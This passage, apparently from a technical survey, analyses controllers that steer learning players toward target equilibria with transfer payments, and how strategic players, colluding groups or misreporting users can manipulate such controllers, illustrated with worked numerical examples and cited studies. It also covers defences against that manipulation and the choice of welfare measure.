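The payments that reach the target have three parts. A part linear in the actions moves the equilibrium, as a price does. A quadratic part stabilises play where the original game is not strongly monotone. A lump sum, which depends on the controller's current reference point but not on the players' actions, shares out the surplus. Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more players, gradient play converges to the target from any start if the quadratic parts meet three conditions:

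1. They add up to zero across the players.
2. They make the game strongly monotone, if necessary after rescaling the players' speeds.
3. They make some weighted sum of the net payoffs concave. The weights must be positive, and no value may appear more than n − 2 times among the n weights.

The quadratic parts are unnecessary if the game is already strongly monotone and the controller maximises a concave weighted sum of rewards whose weights meet the last condition. The controller needs to know the players' reward functions, but not how quickly each player adjusts. The controller in the earlier shared-pollution games also balanced its budget exactly only after it knew the players' preferences.

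Yan and colleagues find that giving one player priority can leave nobody better off, which they call the agent priority paradox. It also appears in the usage game if the controller gives player 1's reward extra weight:

| Weight on player 1's reward | Target usage | Sum of rewards | Surplus over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.33 and 2 | 76.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.63 and 1.55 | 75 | 0 |

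With a weight of 2, the controller's ideal target is for player 1 to use 6.67 units and player 2 none, but the rewards would then total only 66.7, less than the 75 the players earn without steering. At the best permitted target, player 1 earns 56.3 from its usage and must pay 18.8 to player 2 as compensation for using less. Both end up with 37.5, the same as without steering. In a three-firm example, Yan and colleagues found that the stronger the interaction between the firms, the more equal the weights had to be to leave any surplus.

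They also simulated 86 firms whose research partnerships lowered each other's costs. Without transfers, some firms earned less at the target than before, but transfers from the others left every firm better off. Their theorem shows that when the controller maximises the plain sum of rewards and the partnerships have only weak effects, a firm loses reward, and so needs compensation, if its partners have, on average, fewer than half as many partners as it has.

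### Losses on the way to equilibrium

Yan and colleagues guarantee participation only in the long run, and a player may leave before then. Meghrazi and colleagues measured this risk in simulations of shared training. After 200 rounds under a standard scheme, between 79% and 100% of the clients were cumulatively worse off than if they had trained alone.

Limiting each client's contribution so that its cumulative loss never exceeds a set tolerance can keep the shared model from ever improving. The model starts out useless, so every client runs a loss from the beginning, and the limits then cut contributions to zero. This happened in 56 of 57 runs with small tolerances.

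Meghrazi and colleagues instead announce a grace period in advance and count losses only after it ends. They also let each client adapt the last layer of the model to its own data. In an image-recognition test where the clients' data differed greatly, an average of 88% of clients per round did at least as well after the grace period as on their own, compared with 14% under the standard scheme. A controller that only pays, such as the one that steers no-regret players with vanishing payments, does not charge players during the transition, although their rewards from the game may still fall.

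### Players who hold back

Chandak and colleagues assume that players do not plan ahead. They argue that a small group could not manipulate the price anyway, because players influence the controller only through total usage, and each player's effect on that total is negligible. They conjecture that even a large group could not gain, since any change in the price would be temporary and would cost the group money.

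The usage game with a target of 8 is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose that player 1 fixes its usage at x₁ while player 2 follows its gradient. The controller changes the price until the total is 8, so player 2 ends up at 8 − x₁. Player 2's slope must be zero there, which determines the price:

a = 20 − 3(8 − x₁) − x₁ = 2x₁ − 4.

Every unit that player 1 gives up therefore lowers the price by 2. Its payoff after payment is

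x₁(20 − 1.5x₁ − (8 − x₁) − (2x₁ − 4)) = x₁(16 − 2.5x₁),

which is highest at x₁ = 3.2. Player 2 then uses 4.8 units, the price is 2.4, and player 1 keeps 25.6 instead of 24. The price stays at 2.4 for as long as player 1 holds back. Total usage is exactly on target, so the controller sees nothing wrong, but welfare falls from 80 to 79.36. The controller's revenue falls from 32 to 19.2, and if it had promised each player a rebate of 16, it would lose 12.8 per round.

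The same strategy works for a large group of small players. In the earlier example, 100 households each use 10 − p units at a price of p, and the target total is 600. At the price of 4, each uses 6 units and keeps 18. If 50 of them agree to use only 4 units each, the price falls to 2, the other 50 use 8 units each, and each household in the agreement keeps 24. The agreement is fragile because a member that secretly used 8 units would keep about 32.

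None of this affects the argument about small players. A single household that holds back optimally uses 5.94 units and gains about 0.002 over its baseline of 18.

The gain also depends on who receives the revenue. If each player in the usage game receives the other's payment, player 1's net payoff from holding its usage at x₁ becomes 36x₁ − 4.5x₁² − 32, which is highest at 4 units. Identical players receive as much as they pay at the target, so a lower price saves them nothing. A player that pays more than it receives still has a reason to push the price down.

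If the signal is only a term in the players' updates and nobody pays, player 1 gains by using more. If player 1 holds its usage at 5 units, the controller raises the signal until player 2 drops to 3, and player 1's reward rises from 40 to 47.5.

### Misleading a learning algorithm

Players can gain in a similar way by misleading each other's algorithms. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who enter their costs or preferences into a no-regret program, which then plays for them. In one example, two firms choose quantities, each unit costs 1/2 to produce, and the market price is 1 minus total output. If both firms enter their true costs, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36.

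If firm 1 enters a unit cost of only 3/8 into its program, the program produces more, the other firm's program responds by producing less, and firm 1 earns 1/32. The program could not have found this advantage itself, because it only responds to the other program's output and does not account for how its own output changes the other's. When both firms choose strategically which cost to enter, each enters 2/5 and earns only 1/50, less than if both had entered their true costs.

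Users do not always gain by misreporting to their own programs. In this kind of two-firm market, honest reporting is an equilibrium if one firm would produce nothing under honest inputs, or if production costs nothing. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan find that honest inputs are always best in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Users do gain by misreporting in second-price auctions, even though honest bidding is optimal there for people who bid for themselves.

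A player can also exploit a fixed price of 4 in the usage game. If player 1 tells its program that the price is about 2.48, the program uses 4.57 units, player 2 reduces its usage to 3.81, and player 1 keeps 24.4 instead of 24. A player gains by using more than 4 units when the price is fixed, but by using less than 4 when the price responds to total usage.

Players can also exploit a controller that learns their preferences. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a no-regret leader and a follower who knows the leader's rewards. If the follower always responds by a fixed rule, the leader learns the best action against that rule, so the follower can choose a rule that steers the leader toward the outcome the follower wants. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower can efficiently compute the false preferences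 that serve it best.

When several participants train a shared model, one of them can exaggerate its gradients to pull the model toward its own data. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates the effect when the participants are estimating an average. If one of N participants multiplies its gradients by c, the distance between the final estimate and its own data shrinks to N/(c + N − 1) of what it would have been without the manipulation. With two participants and c = 3, the distance halves. Chen and Wang design budget-balanced payments between neighbours in the network that keep a participant's total gain from manipulation finite, however long training lasts.

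### Large groups and slow controllers

One defence is to have many players. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) explains that as more players share a resource, each one's effect on the price usually becomes negligible, but that such results guarantee nothing for small and medium-sized markets. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) adds that these guarantees limit what each player could gain by misreporting, but the outcome can still change substantially if a small fraction of players misreport anyway.

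In some markets the damage is limited even with few players. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) studies users who bid for network capacity. If users take the price as given, a price equal to marginal cost maximises welfare. If they anticipate their effect on the price, at most about 34% of that welfare is lost, however many users there are. An earlier paper of the same title, by Johari and Tsitsiklis, shows that the loss is at most 25% when capacity is fixed. These bounds apply to the equilibrium of a particular bidding scheme, not to players who manipulate a controller over time.

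The other defence is to make the controller react slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses a leader who learns from a follower that plans ahead but discounts payoffs by a factor γ < 1 per round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader waits D rounds before using each response, misleading the leader can gain the follower at most γ^D/(1 − γ) in discounted future payoffs. The follower therefore never gives up more than that in the current round. With γ = 0.99, a delay of about 920 rounds lowers this limit to 0.01. The leader also needs a learning method that tolerates responses that fall short of the follower's best by up to this amount.

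Delay also discourages exploitation in the usage game. A player that cuts its usage from 4 units to 3.2 loses money at first because the price has not yet fallen. If the players' step size is 0.1 and the controller's is 0.2, the player is ahead overall after 11 rounds. With a controller step of 0.02, getting ahead takes about 250 rounds, so a player that expects to leave before then gains nothing by holding usage at 3.2. But a player that stays indefinitely and values later rounds as much as the current one still gains. As γ approaches 1, the limit that Haghtalab and colleagues derived grows without bound for any fixed delay.

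### Whose welfare counts

All of these schemes take the controller's chosen welfare measure as given. A proof that play reaches the optimum does not show that the measure is good.

In the symmetric usage game, many reasonable measures lead to the same target of 4 units each. They diverge when players differ. Suppose an empty facility is worth 20 per unit to player 1 but only 14 to player 2:

| Outcome | Usage | Rewards before payments | Sum |
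|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.75 and 2.75 | 49.6 and 11.3 | 60.9 |
| Highest sum of rewards | 6.4 and 0.4 | 64 and 2.8 | 66.8 |
| Highest product of rewards | 3.43 and 3.01 | 40.6 and 18.2 | 58.9 |

Maximising the sum almost excludes player 2 because player 2 values the facility less. Maximising the product divides usage nearly equally but makes the sum lower than it is without steering. Yan and colleagues' argument implies that payments that add up to zero cannot bring the players to this nearly equal division without leaving at least one worse off than before.

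The sum also treats a unit of reward as equally valuable to everyone. If rewards measure willingness to pay, a player may be willing to pay 20 rather than 14 for the facility only because it has more money. Refunds can compensate player 2 in money, but the controller still has to decide how to share the surplus, since any division that leaves both players at or above their baseline meets the participation requirement.

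The welfare measure may also leave out some of the people affected. In another simulation by Yan and colleagues, four competing firms set prices, and the controller maximised a weighted sum of their profits. No firm lost money, and the weighted sum rose substantially. All four firms raised their prices, but the measure did not include their customers.
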